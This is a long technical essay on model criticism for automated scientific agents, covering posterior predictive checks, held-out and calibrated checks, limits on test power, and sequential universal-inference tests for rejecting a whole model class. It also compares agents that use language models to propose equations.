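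The epidemiologist Sander Greenland was unconvinced, and their exchange appears in Gelman and Greenland (2014), *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Greenland said that a measurement of 500 suggests miscoded data or badly wrong background assumptions, and that he would want to know this before combining the measurement with the prior. He compared the posterior check to testing a classifier on its training data. Gelman answered that "using the data twice" has no mathematical definition, and that a probability conditional on the data uses them once. Greenland pointed out that the data appear on both sides of the conditioning bar in Gelman's own formula. He suggested reporting a prior or recalibrated check alongside the posterior one, which would settle most of the practical dispute.

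Gelman's position makes sense for an analyst who studies the plots and knows which features matter. It is riskier for an automated agent that continues whenever the p-value exceeds 0.05, because that agent treats the p-value as calibrated. In the table above, it would accept a model that the data rule out. The agent could also look at the plots, but it would still need a way to decide which differences are large enough to act on.

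The number of checks also matters when an agent uses them as pass-or-fail tests. If it runs 100 calibrated checks on an adequate model and rejects at 0.05, it will get five false alarms on average. Gelman and colleagues see no need to correct for trying many statistics, but their reason, that each one only describes another aspect of the fit, doesn't apply to a pass-or-fail rule. Even one calibrated p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, corresponding to odds of at most about 2.5 to 1 against the model by Bayarri and Berger's conversion.

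### Repairs that keep all the data

Bayarri and Berger proposed removing the statistic's own contribution from the posterior before simulating the replicates. If $t$ is the observed value of the statistic, parameter values come from

$$p(\theta\mid y\setminus t)\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(t\mid\theta)}.$$

For the four measurements, this gives the same calibrated p-value as the classical t-test. But the denominator, the probability density of the statistic for each parameter value, often has no formula, so the agent must estimate it by simulation. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) adds that each new statistic requires a new calculation. If the statistic contains all the information in the data about the parameters, as the number of heads does, removing it leaves only the prior, and the method becomes Box's check.

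Robins and colleagues also describe recalibrating the p-value by simulation. The analyst runs the whole check on many simulated datasets and sees how unusual the p-value from the real data is among the simulated ones. This works for almost any statistic but usually requires refitting the model to every simulated dataset. If one fit takes an hour, 1,000 refits take about six weeks of computing.

Recalibration cannot add information that the original check lacked. Moran and colleagues fit a normal distribution with known spread to data from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that the average does not converge as the sample grows. With the average as the statistic, the p-value approaches 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy. Recalibration spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 1 in both cases, so they still do not distinguish the right model from the wrong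 one. Robins and colleagues' correction restores power when the fit absorbs part of a pattern, but it cannot help here because the fit absorbs the average completely.

### Held-out checks

A simpler solution is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on another:

$$p=P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}})\ge T(y^{\text{new}})\mid y^{\text{fit}}\big).$$

The held-out data $y^{\text{new}}$ are not used in the fit, so the replicates are not fitted to them. In the Cauchy example, the averages of the two parts differ far more than they would under a normal distribution, and with enough data the check almost always rejects the model. Moran and colleagues also tried a regression with 100 coefficients and 50 data points. When the prior was too loose to stop the model from fitting noise, the posterior check and two recalibrated versions of it passed the model, but the held-out check rejected it.

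The first version of this method, Moran and colleagues' population predictive check, averaged the p-value over new datasets from the real process. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) found in experiments that this version was not calibrated. Moran and colleagues then confirmed this with a proof and replaced their check with the version above, which Li and Huggins had developed independently. Both groups proved that the new version is calibrated in large samples for statistics that behave roughly like averages.

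Splitting the data reduces the check's power. In the coin example, if the agent fits the first 50 alternating tosses and tests the last 50, it finds 50 runs where it expects about 25. That is seven standard deviations above the expected number, compared with nearly ten without the split, and is still decisive. But if the agent holds out a random half of the tosses, as machine-learning software commonly does, it breaks up the alternation. The held-out tosses have about 34 runs on average, only a little more than two standard deviations above the expected number. The way an agent splits its data can therefore hide the pattern it is looking for. Moran and colleagues also note that the method excludes statistics that need all the observations at once.

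Li and Huggins also found that a single split may have low power, however much data there is, if the model can match the average value of the statistic. Their example is a normal model that assumes the wrong amount of noise, checked with the average of the data as the statistic and a 5% threshold. By their formula, the check rejects the model about 33% of the time when the real noise is twice the assumed level, but less than once in 10,000 times when it is half the assumed level. An agent that overstates its measurement error could therefore keep passing this check even as it collects more data.

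Li and Huggins's remedy is a divided check, which combines the p-values from several splits. With enough data, its power approaches 100%. They recommend the single split for small datasets and large faults, and the divided check for large datasets and subtle faults. An agent with plenty of computing time could run both, provided it accounts for having two chances of a false alarm.

### Telling candidate models apart

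A model can also pass because the check is too easy. Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022), in *The Posterior Predictive Null*, generated points in three clear clusters and fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters. All four passed a held-out check based on the likelihood. The one-cluster model passed because it could stretch its single cluster to cover all the points. An agent that tried this model first might have accepted it without trying the others.

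The posterior predictive null check takes simulated data from one fitted model and runs them through the predictive check of another. If the simulated data pass, that check cannot distinguish the two models. In the cluster example, data from the one- and two-cluster models failed the three-cluster model's check, so the third cluster made a detectable difference. Data from the three-cluster model passed the four-cluster model's check, so the fourth cluster made no difference that this statistic could detect.

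In the coin example, an agent could use this to choose a statistic. Suppose it has fitted both the independent-toss model and a model in which each toss depends on the last. Sequences simulated from the second model alternate almost perfectly. They have about 50 heads, so they pass the first model's check on the number of heads, but they have close to 100 runs, so they fail its check on runs. The agent would learn that only the number of runs can distinguish the two models.

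Once the models are fitted, the comparison takes little compute because it needs only simulated data. However, comparing every pair of 250 candidate programs in both directions would require 62,250 comparisons for each statistic. Like stacking, the comparison covers only models that the agent has already written down.

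## What model checks cannot detect

A coin that keeps landing heads twice and then tails twice is as predictable as one that alternates, yet it passes the two checks an agent would probably try first, counting heads and counting runs. In 100 tosses it gives 50 heads, the average for a fair coin, and 50 runs, close to the expected 51 (with a standard deviation of about 5). The run count misses the pattern because it reflects only the average length of the runs. A fair coin produces about 25 runs of one toss, 12 or 13 of two, and 12 or 13 longer ones. This coin produces 50 runs of two, so the missing short runs and the missing long runs cancel out in the average.

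The agent could instead compare each toss with the one two places earlier. For this coin the two always differ, which exposes the pattern at once. But a coin that repeats the eight tosses TTTHTHHH passes that check too:

| Repeating pattern, 100 tosses | Heads | Runs | Tosses that differ from the one two earlier | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, on average | 50 | 51 | 49 | about 7 |
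| HT | 50 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| HHTT | 50 | 50 | 98 | 2 |
| TTTHTHHH | 49 | 50 | 49 | 3 |

The longest run still exposes the eight-toss pattern, but a suitable pattern of 64 tosses could pass that check as well.

Adding more checks cannot solve this. There are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible sequences of 100 tosses, and a fair coin produces each with the same probability. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore rejects 5% of the sequences and accepts the rest. A machine that always produced any one of the accepted sequences would pass the check every time, even though it is not a fair coin. The same holds for any combination of checks whose overall false-alarm rate is 5%. The agent can choose which 5% of sequences to reject, but rejecting more would raise the false-alarm rate.

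### Limits that apply to every test

*Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (Freedman, 2009) shows that no test of independence has power against every form of dependence. Even if the observations are independent, no test can reliably tell whether they all come from one distribution or each from its own. These results allow the model to be wrong in any way, and tests regain their power once someone restricts the possibilities. Freedman says in *Limits of Econometrics* that checks work when the breakdown is local, "a technical problem which has a technical fix". Finding the right model from data requires strong prior theory to narrow the possibilities.

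Hennig (2021), in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*, gives the example of a balance with an unknown offset that affects every reading equally, where each reading also has its own random error. If the total standard deviation is 1 gram and the offset accounts for 10% of the variance, 10,000 readings give a standard error of about 0.01 grams, but the typical error of their average is 0.32 grams, over 30 times larger. No statistic calculated from the readings can detect the offset, because they look exactly like independent readings of a slightly different weight. Hennig proves this for normally distributed errors with the same correlation between every pair. Repeating the whole series on other balances would reveal the problem.

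Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, found a limit that remains even when the observations are independent and come from a single distribution. He also assumes that the model has no parameters left to fit. In his analysis, each way of being wrong is a direction, meaning a pattern of too many observations in some places and too few in others. Directions are orthogonal if their patterns are uncorrelated, and there are infinitely many orthogonal directions. For any test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$,

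$$\sum_i(\text{power}_i-\alpha)^2\le\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right),$$

where $\text{power}_i$ is the test's power against a fault of size $K$ in direction $i$. The size is relative to sampling noise, so the same $K$ stands for a smaller fault in a larger dataset. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $K=2$, a test designed for one known direction detects the fault 64% of the time. If a test spreads its power evenly over several directions, the inequality gives these upper limits:

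| Number of directions | Highest possible power in each |
|---|---|
| 12 | 51% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 7% |

More data allow the test to detect smaller faults, but at that smaller size it faces the same limit.

Some tests detect any fixed fault given enough data. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the model. But Janssen notes that it is mainly sensitive to shifts in the median, so it may need far more data to detect other faults. An agent with a fixed dataset cannot rely on having enough. Janssen advises finding out which faults a test detects well, and choosing a test according to the faults that matter in the experiment.

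Flexible model classes pose a further problem. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, ask when data can show that no model in a class predicts perfectly. They assume independent observations from one distribution and require a guarantee that holds whatever that distribution is. If the class cannot fit all $n$ observations exactly, the data can always show this. If it can fit any $N$ observations exactly, the probability of showing it is at most

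$$\alpha+\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

With 100 observations, a 5% false-rejection rate and a model class that can fit a million points, a test has at most a 5.5% chance of rejecting the class when it is wrong, barely better than the 5% it would get by rejecting at random.

Between these extremes, whether data can count against a class of models depends on the class. Müller and colleagues consider functions that take a limited number of distinct values, as regression trees do. A function with 1,341 values can fit 100 points perfectly, but the data can still count against the class. As in the birthday problem, if a perfect function with so few values existed, 100 observations would contain a repeated value at least 97.5% of the time, so 100 different values are evidence against it. Data cannot provide such evidence against linear models with far more inputs than observations.

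"Wrong" here means only that prediction is imperfect, so random noise alone makes every model wrong. The result is more useful as a warning that an agent which responds to each misfit by making its model class more flexible can end up with a class that its data could never refute.

### Three blind spots

Even a well-chosen check can only use the data already collected. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated system whose response levels off at high inputs. Within the range sampled first, a straight line was almost indistinguishable from the true curve. The evidence against the line became decisive only when the paper's program ran an experiment 2.6 times beyond the edge of that range.

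An agent that chooses experiments only to improve its parameter estimates may never run an experiment that would show its model is wrong. Ma and colleagues prove this with a model of two experiments. In the model, the first experiment's average result depends on an unknown parameter, while the second's is always zero. The second average is actually not zero, but the model implies that the second experiment carries no information about the parameter, so the agent keeps repeating the first, where the model is right. The remedy is to choose experiments that test the whole class of models.

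Checks can also miss a fault when errors cancel in the chosen statistic, as the short and long runs did. For the same reason, a model with a single stretched cluster passed the likelihood check on Moran and colleagues' three-cluster data. That check depends on the points' average squared distance from the centre, which the fitted spread matches even though the model puts many points in gaps where the data have none. Counting the points in those gaps would have exposed the fault.

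Finally, candidate models can agree because they all leave out the same mechanism. Ma and colleagues point out that candidates can stop disagreeing while the whole class remains wrong. A hundred coin models that all treat tosses as independent will agree that the next toss after HHT is about equally likely to be heads or tails, although it is certain to be tails. An agent that asks one language model for 250 candidate programs should be careful about treating their agreement as confirmation. If every program ignores the same cause of flood damage, their agreement is not evidence that the cause is unimportant.

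### Wrong enough to matter

Large datasets create the opposite problem, because a test can reject a model for a fault too small to matter. If a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, which is fair enough for starting a football match, a test at the 5% level will reject the hypothesis that it is fair about half the time after 960,000 tosses, and almost always after ten million. *On approximate validation of models* (2019) credits Berkson with noticing this about the chi-squared test in 1938. Gelman has remarked that he could reject any of his models with enough data. This applies to an agent's models too, and the p-value does not measure whether the fault matters.

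One remedy is to measure the size of the misfit. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2010) proposes using $N^*$, the sample size at which a given test would reject the model half the time. $N^*$ is about 960,000 for the 50.1% coin and about 96 for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a test on 1,239 blood pressure observations strongly rejected a normal distribution (p = 0.0016), and Lindsay and Liu suggest that the sample size might explain the rejection.

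A large $N^*$ means the test would need a lot of data to detect the fault. This can happen because the fault is small or because the test is a poor choice. If a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, a check on the number of runs needs only six tosses to detect the pattern. A check on the number of heads will never detect it, so its $N^*$ is infinite.

Another remedy is to test whether the model is close enough to the data. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Liu and Briol, 2024) modifies a test based on the kernel Stein discrepancy, a measure of distance between data and model. The discrepancy uses the slope of the model's log-density, so it works even when the density is known only up to a constant factor. The standard test rejects a model when this distance is distinguishable from zero, while the modified test rejects only when it is distinguishably larger than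 a chosen tolerance. A researcher can base the tolerance on the share of bad observations they want to allow, such as 1% from faulty sensors.

The right tolerance depends on the purpose. A 1% tolerance on the motion of Mercury's perihelion would have been reasonable for finding the planet with a telescope, but it would have hidden the anomaly that Newton's theory could not explain. Ma and colleagues make this choice explicit by looking for the simplest class whose best member has an average error below a limit $\epsilon$ over a stated range of experiments. An agent needs to know both the limit and the range before it uses such a rule, because otherwise it could choose them after seeing the misfit so that any model would pass.

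### Can a neural network learn what to look for?

All these checks require someone to choose a statistic. Particle physicists have tried to avoid this choice by training neural networks to learn whatever distinguishes real data from simulated data. They have used this approach to search for departures from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and the forces between them, apart from gravity. They do not know what form a departure would take, so they cannot design a test for one particular form.

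The New Physics Learning Machine trains a network to estimate how much more or less often each kind of event occurs than the Standard Model predicts, then measures how much this correction improves the fit. A flexible network also improves the fit by learning noise, so users need to know how much improvement to expect by chance. To do this, they limit the network's weights until the results on simulated data follow a standard distribution. In *Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit*, Lei (2026) objects that the same limit then determines both which signals the network can describe and whether the p-value is correct.

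Lei instead divides the events into ten parts, trains the network on nine and scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. A network that has learned noise predicts the held-out events worse than the Standard Model does, so overfitting lowers its score. In one benchmark with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate stayed between about 3% and 7%.

That benchmark has about 2,000 background events, which become exponentially rarer as a measured quantity increases. Lei added three kinds of signal and tried two learners, a small neural network and one that combined smooth curves with narrow bumps. The table gives each learner's power at the 5% level.

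| Added signal | Neural network | Curves and bumps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 events in a narrow peak where background is rare | 65% | 76% |
| 180 events spread broadly | 36% | 33% |
| 90 events in a narrow peak where background is common | 93% | 91% |

In the first row, the network detected ten extra events among 2,000 about two times in three. A check on the total would barely register them, since the total varies by about 45 from chance alone. A test aimed at the right place would almost never miss them, because only about two background events fall under that peak. The network has less power than the aimed test because nobody told it where to look.

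The learners were much worse at detecting the 180 broadly spread events, even though there were 18 times as many. A small error in the scale of the measurements can produce a similar excess, so adjusting the scale to fit the data absorbs part of the signal. When Lei increased the uncertainty in the scale, sensitivity to this signal fell further, but sensitivity to the 90-event peak hardly changed.

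The design of the learner also affects which signals it finds. The learner with bumps was better at finding the 10-event peak because its bumps were about as wide as the peak. Tighter limits on the network's weights helped the network find the broad signal but made it worse at finding the 90-event peak. In a second benchmark, with five measured quantities per event, Lei's network was less sensitive than the New Physics Learning Machine to a narrow signal from a hypothetical heavy particle but more sensitive to a broad distortion.

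The general limit also applies to learned tests, because Janssen's inequality covers every rule that turns data into a decision to accept or reject, including rules that train a network first. Janssen (2003) adds, in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, that no adaptive test is best overall. A network can search many more directions than a person could list, which helps when nobody knows what the fault looks like, but its architecture, training and inputs still determine in which directions its power is high.

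The inputs matter most when the fault is in how observations relate to each other. Lei's method assumes that events are independent. If an agent treated each toss of the HHTT coin as a separate event, the network could learn only the share of heads, and the coin would pass the check. Giving the network stretches of three consecutive tosses would expose the pattern, since only four of the eight possible sequences occur.

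## Choosing experiments that can refute a whole class of models

If all of an agent's data come from the region where its model works, a better statistic cannot reveal the model's fault. The agent has to run an experiment outside that region. The standard rule from Bayesian experimental design is to choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the result would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the model's parameters on average. This rule makes sense when the model class contains the true process, but otherwise it can lead the agent to skip the one experiment that would show the fault.

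### Where the usual rule goes wrong

The arithmetic behind the two-experiment proof by Ma and colleagues shows how the rule fails. The agent's model gives the first experiment an unknown mean $\theta$ and the second a mean of zero, and both have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the agent's uncertainty about $\theta$ has variance $v_n$ after $n$ measurements, running the first experiment again has an expected gain of

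$$\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{v_n}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The second experiment has an expected gain of exactly zero, because in the model its result does not depend on $\theta$. Suppose that $\sigma=1$ and the agent starts with a variance of 1. After 1,000 runs of the first experiment, the expected gain from another run is only 0.0005, but this is still above zero, so the agent runs the first experiment again. In reality the second experiment's mean is not zero, and if it is far enough from zero, a few runs would show this. Planning further ahead would not help, because under the model no number of runs of the second experiment gives any information about $\theta$.

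A common alternative is to keep several candidate models and run the experiment on which their predictions differ most. This works if one of the candidates is right. But if all of them set the second mean to zero, they make the same prediction for the second experiment, so the agent again has no reason to run it.

Other methods try to make the choice of experiment depend less on the model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice as a game against an opponent who can distort the results, up to a fixed limit, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function. In the paper's experiments, this method did about as well as the standard rule when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong. Both methods reduce the effect of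 a wrong model class on the choice of experiments, but they don't test whether the class is wrong.

### One parameter setting for all experiments

Ma and colleagues instead choose experiments by how badly the whole class would fail on them. Suppose the agent divides its runs among several experiments and gives experiment $e$ a share $w(e)$. Their measure, class-level distinguishability, is

$$J(w)=\min_\theta\sum_e w(e)\,D\big(P^*(\cdot\mid e)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid e)\big),$$

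where $P^*$ is the true distribution of results, $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The minimum is outside the sum, so a single value of $\theta$ has to explain all the experiments at once.

If someone times the table-tennis ball's falls from only one height, the drag-free model can match the average time with some value of gravity. No single value matches the times for falls from both one metre and twenty metres.

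Ma and colleagues work out the measure for a simple case of this kind. The class gives two experiments the same unknown mean, but their true means are two noise standard deviations apart. For normal distributions with equal noise, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. If a share $w$ of the runs goes to the first experiment, the best compromise lies $2(1-w)$ from the first true mean and $2w$ from the second, so

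$$J(w)=w\,\frac{[2(1-w)]^2}{2}+(1-w)\,\frac{(2w)^2}{2}=2w(1-w).$$

This is the average evidence against the class per observation, on a logarithmic scale. Rejecting the class at the 5% level takes a total of $\log 20$, or about 3.

| Share of runs on the first experiment | Score per observation | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 10% | 0.18 | 17 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 8 |
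| 50% | 0.5 | 6 |

An agent that runs only one of the two experiments learns nothing about the fault, however many runs it does. Three runs of each should be about enough. That total of six is a best case, because it assumes the agent has correctly guessed both means in advance. Fitting the shared mean also absorbs some noise, so the agent needs about one more observation. In simulations, Ma and colleagues needed 1.12 to 1.28 times as many observations as the formula gives.

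An agent does not know the true distribution, so Ma and colleagues' program substitutes the predictions of a proposed edit, which is a change to the model's structure such as a new term for drag. For each edit, the program calculates how far the results would lie from the whole current class if the edit were right, and looks for an experiment that makes this distance large. If the edit is wrong, the program may waste an experiment, but it uses the distance only to choose experiments and relies on their results to decide whether to reject the class.

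### A test that stays valid whenever the agent stops

An agent that chooses experiments one at a time will want to check its model after each result, but repeating an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely. Testing at the 5% level ten times, at even intervals as data accumulate, raises the chance of rejecting a correct model to about 19%, and an agent that never stops testing will eventually reject it.

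Ma and colleagues use a test without this problem. After $n$ results $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$, they calculate

$$E_n=\frac{\prod_{s=1}^n q_s(Y_s)}{\max_\theta\prod_{s=1}^n p_\theta(Y_s)}.$$

The numerator of the ratio is the probability that the agent's predictions assigned to the results, with each prediction $q_s$ fixed before the agent saw the result $Y_s$. The denominator is the probability of the same results under the best-fitting member of the class, chosen after seeing them. The agent rejects the class at the 5% level if the ratio reaches 20.

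Suppose the class treats coin tosses as independent, but the agent suspects that they alternate. From the second toss on, the agent gives a 90% probability to each toss differing from the one before. After six alternating tosses, its predictions give the sequence a probability of $0.5\times0.9^5$, or 0.295, while the best member of the class gives it $0.5^6$, or 0.0156. The ratio is 18.9, just short of the threshold. A seventh alternating toss raises it past the threshold, to 31.7.

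The proof that the agent can stop at any time has three steps:

1. Suppose the class is correct and $\theta^*$ is the true parameter value. Replace the best fit in the bottom line with $\theta^*$. Each new result then multiplies the ratio by $q_s(Y_s)/p_{\theta^*}(Y_s)$. The average of this factor is 1, because averaging over the true distribution cancels the $p_{\theta^*}$ and leaves the sum of $q_s$ over all possible results. The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, starting from 1.
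2. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20 in a fair game, however long it lasts.
3. The best-fitting member gives the results at least as high a probability as $\theta^*$ does. The real ratio is therefore never larger than the one in step 1, and cannot reach 20 more often.

The agent can examine each result as it arrives, use earlier results to choose the next experiment, and stop at any time. But it must fix the model class and each prediction in advance. If it adjusts a prediction after seeing the result, the guarantee no longer holds.

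The guarantee also requires the fitting program to find the best member of the class. If the program gets stuck on poor parameter values, the denominator is too small and the agent may reject a correct class. Ma and colleagues repeated their calculations with tighter numerical settings, which changed at most 0.25% of the decisions.

The test is a form of universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) developed in *Universal Inference* for problems where the usual likelihood ratio test has no known threshold, such as deciding whether data come from one cluster or two. The basic version splits the data in half, fits any alternative to one half, and compares it on the other half with the best fit in the class. The sequential version refits the alternative after each observation and uses it to predict the next. Wasserman and colleagues trace the sequential idea to Abraham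 Wald, who suggested it in passing, and to Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund, who analysed it in depth in the 1970s.

Universal inference gives up power in exchange for its guarantee on false alarms. According to *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), it typically loses a factor of about 2 to 4 in efficiency in simple problems where the ordinary test works. Wasserman and colleagues tried the split version on 200 simulated points with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rate was close to zero, and the test detected a second cluster less often than a resampling-based test, which has no such guarantee.

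Power also depends on the agent's predictions. If the coin keeps landing heads twice and then tails twice, an agent that always predicts alternation will have its ratio fall by 64% every two tosses, and it will never reject the class. Even without a theory, an agent could soon predict this coin well enough to reject independence by keeping a table of what followed each pair of consecutive tosses.

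### How the method performs

Ma and colleagues tested their program on 400 simulated systems that were new to it. Each system has a mechanism that the program's starting class of models may lack. The six types of mechanism are interactions between variables, responses that level off, external driving forces, higher-order dynamics, dependence on past states, and changes in how the instrument converts the system's state into a measurement.

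The program starts with data from eight experiments. In each round, a trained policy proposes 16 edits and 32 possible experiments for each, and the program scores these pairs. It then runs one experiment and updates the test. While the ratio stays below the threshold, the program keeps fitting models from the current class. If the ratio crosses the threshold, the program adopts an edit that the evidence supports, or reports that its library of edits is insufficient.

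Because the program may test several classes in turn, it divides the permitted 5% error rate among them, with 2.5% for the first class. This raises the first threshold from 20 to 40. The division may be stricter than necessary. Wasserman and colleagues show that an analyst who tests successively larger classes needs no such correction, because a false rejection can only happen once the analyst has reached a correct class, and the same reasoning seems to apply here.

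The table gives results for a budget of 32 experiments. Exact recovery means the program found the true mechanism. LLM-ACES and LLM-AutoSciLab are earlier systems that combine language models with automated equation fitting and choose their own experiments.

| Method | Exact recovery | Experiments run | Models fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits and experiments chosen together | 89.5% | 18.7 | 46 |
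| Same class test, edits and experiments chosen separately | 79.5% | 21.6 | 68 |
| Large fixed library of terms | 77.0% | 26.8 | 422 |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 76.25% | 23.8 | 76 |
| LLM-ACES | 73.5% | 24.9 | 168 |
| Revision triggered by large residuals | 62.0% | 25.1 | 45 |
| Experiments chosen by candidate disagreement | 57.75% | 28.7 | 41 |
| Experiments spread evenly | 47.0% | 30.9 | 38 |

The full method outperformed the strongest alternative by 10 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 13.75). Both used the same class test, so the difference comes from choosing edits and experiments together. The full method also did better with 32 experiments than the alternative did with 64 (87.5%).

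Using the same parameters across experiments matters. When Ma and colleagues let the scoring step refit the parameters for each experiment, recovery dropped to 70.5%. An agent that fits every dataset separately therefore loses much of the evidence against its framework.

Ma and colleagues also counted unneeded revisions in environments where the starting class was adequate. The full method made them in 1.9% of cases, the version that chose edits and experiments separately in 2.2%, and the version triggered by large residuals in 6.8%. The class test therefore seems to prevent most false alarms, and choosing edits and experiments together mainly helps the program find the right mechanism.

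The test rejected a correct class 2.1% of the time, within the permitted 2.5%. It rejected 93.9% of wrong classes when the fault was fairly easy to expose, after a median of 7.8 experiments. When the fault was harder to distinguish, it rejected 80.5% and needed 15.6 experiments. Delayed measurements increased the number of experiments before the first rejection from 6.8 to 10.8.

The method also had an advantage on systems that Ma and colleagues had not designed. On ODEBench, a collection of 63 differential-equation systems, its recovery rate was 69.8%, compared with 57.1% for the best competing method. On 60 systems from ODEBase, a biology collection, the rates were 73.3% and 60.0%. The method also succeeded more often in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws.

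### When the missing mechanism is not in the library

In the main test, the program could build the right answer from its library of edits. Ma and colleagues also created 200 environments to test it on mechanisms the library cannot express: sudden switching between regimes, delays spread over a range of times, fractional-order memory (a form of long memory), and hysteresis, where a system's response depends on the path it took.

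The program rejected its current class in 92.5% of these environments, correctly reported that its library was insufficient in 88%, and endorsed a wrong model in 5.5%. The version that chose edits and experiments separately reported an insufficient library in 70% and endorsed a wrong model in 14%. These results are encouraging because an agent that can only choose from a list would otherwise tend to settle for the least bad option. In 1859, it would have been better to conclude that no available repair worked than to propose the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit.

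The fixed library still limits this result. The 89.5% measures how well the program selects and combines edits from a list its designers wrote, for a benchmark they also wrote. Recovery fell only slightly when the list grew, from 90.0% with 32 candidate edits per round to 88.5% with 64. But a scientist might consider far more than 64 changes, and no edit in the library would have replaced Newton's force with curved space-time.

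The 88% may also be too optimistic for stranger mechanisms. The test can reject a class only if some other prediction beats it, and those predictions come from the library's edits. The excluded mechanisms resemble ones in the library, as a delay spread over several times resembles a single delay, so a wrong edit can still predict better than the current class and help to reject it. If a mechanism resembled nothing in the library, every edit might predict as badly as the current class, and the program would keep fitting that class. An agent could guard against this by adding a flexible learner that makes predictions without proposing a mechanism, since Wasserman and colleagues allow the alternative to be any estimator.

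In the synthetic environments, an adequate class is exactly right, so the guarantee against false rejection applies to it. Models used in real laboratories are approximations, and the test makes no allowance for errors within the limit $\epsilon$ in Ma and colleagues' goal. With enough data, the test will reject these models for errors too small to matter.

Sometimes the experiments cannot single out one mechanism. When several structures predicted the same results, the program found the exact form used in the simulation in 34% to 52% of cases and an equivalent form in at least 94%. An equivalent form is good enough for prediction, as long as the agent doesn't present it as the true mechanism.

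### Two related agents

An agent may also stop improving because its experiments cannot determine the parameters, as with the orbit of Lexell's comet. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes an agent that checks for this. It calculates how the predictions respond to small changes in each parameter and looks for combinations of changes that leave every prediction the same. It then checks whether any experiment of the current kind could separate the parameters involved. From this, the agent decides whether to keep searching, run a better experiment of the same kind, or change the kind of experiment.

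When a drug is taken by mouth, blood measurements depend on the fraction the body absorbs divided by the volume the drug spreads through, so they cannot determine the two separately. Sampling more often or running a longer study does not help. Injecting the drug into a vein does, because the absorbed fraction is then 100% by definition. On ODEBench, the constants were identifiable from the start in 60 of the 62 systems that have constants. For one electrical circuit, no experiment that the benchmark's protocol allows could determine all of the constants.

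The check takes the current model as given, so it cannot replace a test of the class. For the alternating coin, the probability of heads is easy to determine, so the verdict would be to keep searching, which is reasonable but would be the same if the tosses were independent. The check is most useful for ruling out a rival explanation before an agent concludes that its framework is wrong. The evidence that a language model can act on the verdicts is thin. In five scored trials with Gemini models in 2026, the model had only two kinds of experiment to choose from and requested the right one three times.

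*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses a language model to widen the class of models. The agent fits a pool of candidate models and chooses the experiments on which they disagree most. If the best candidate's median relative error is above a threshold, the agent prompts a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna in the main experiments, for new structures. On ChemBench, a set of simulated chemical reactions, the agent predicted the results of new experiments more accurately than LLM-AutoSciLab from the same number of observations. In one reaction, it requested new models after 15 experiments because the fit was poor, and one of the new laws sharply reduced the error.

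Murphy's agent has no fixed library of edits, because GPT-5.6 Luna can propose any equation it can write. The agent's trigger for revision, an error threshold, is weaker than Ma and colleagues' test because it does not control how often the agent revises an adequate model class. Murphy also notes that using a median can delay revision after a single informative failure, since one bad prediction among many good ones barely changes the median.

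Disagreement and residual triggers were among the weakest methods in Ma and colleagues' comparison, but the comparison did not include Murphy's agent, whose language model might make up for some of the difference. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), which describes a similar loop, concludes that language models are more useful for generating hypotheses than for predicting results directly. An agent could ask a language model for edits and use the class test to decide when the current class has failed. The test's guarantee against false rejection would still hold, because it does not depend on where the predictions come from.

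## Language models as critics of statistical models

Murphy's agent uses a language model to propose new equations when the old ones fit badly. A language model can also choose test statistics that show where a statistical model fails, which normally takes someone who knows both the model and the subject.

### From a fixed grammar to open-ended programs

Early systems automated the choice of a model but not its criticism. *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) presented the beginnings of an "automatic statistician" for measurements taken over time. The program builds models from five kinds of component, including smooth curves, straight lines and repeating cycles. It can add components, multiply them, or switch them on and off at certain dates. At each step it tries small changes to the current model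 and keeps the version with the best score, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It then describes the result in an English report. In four centuries of solar data, it found a cycle of 10.8 years and a flat stretch between 1643 and 1716, when sunspots were extremely rare.

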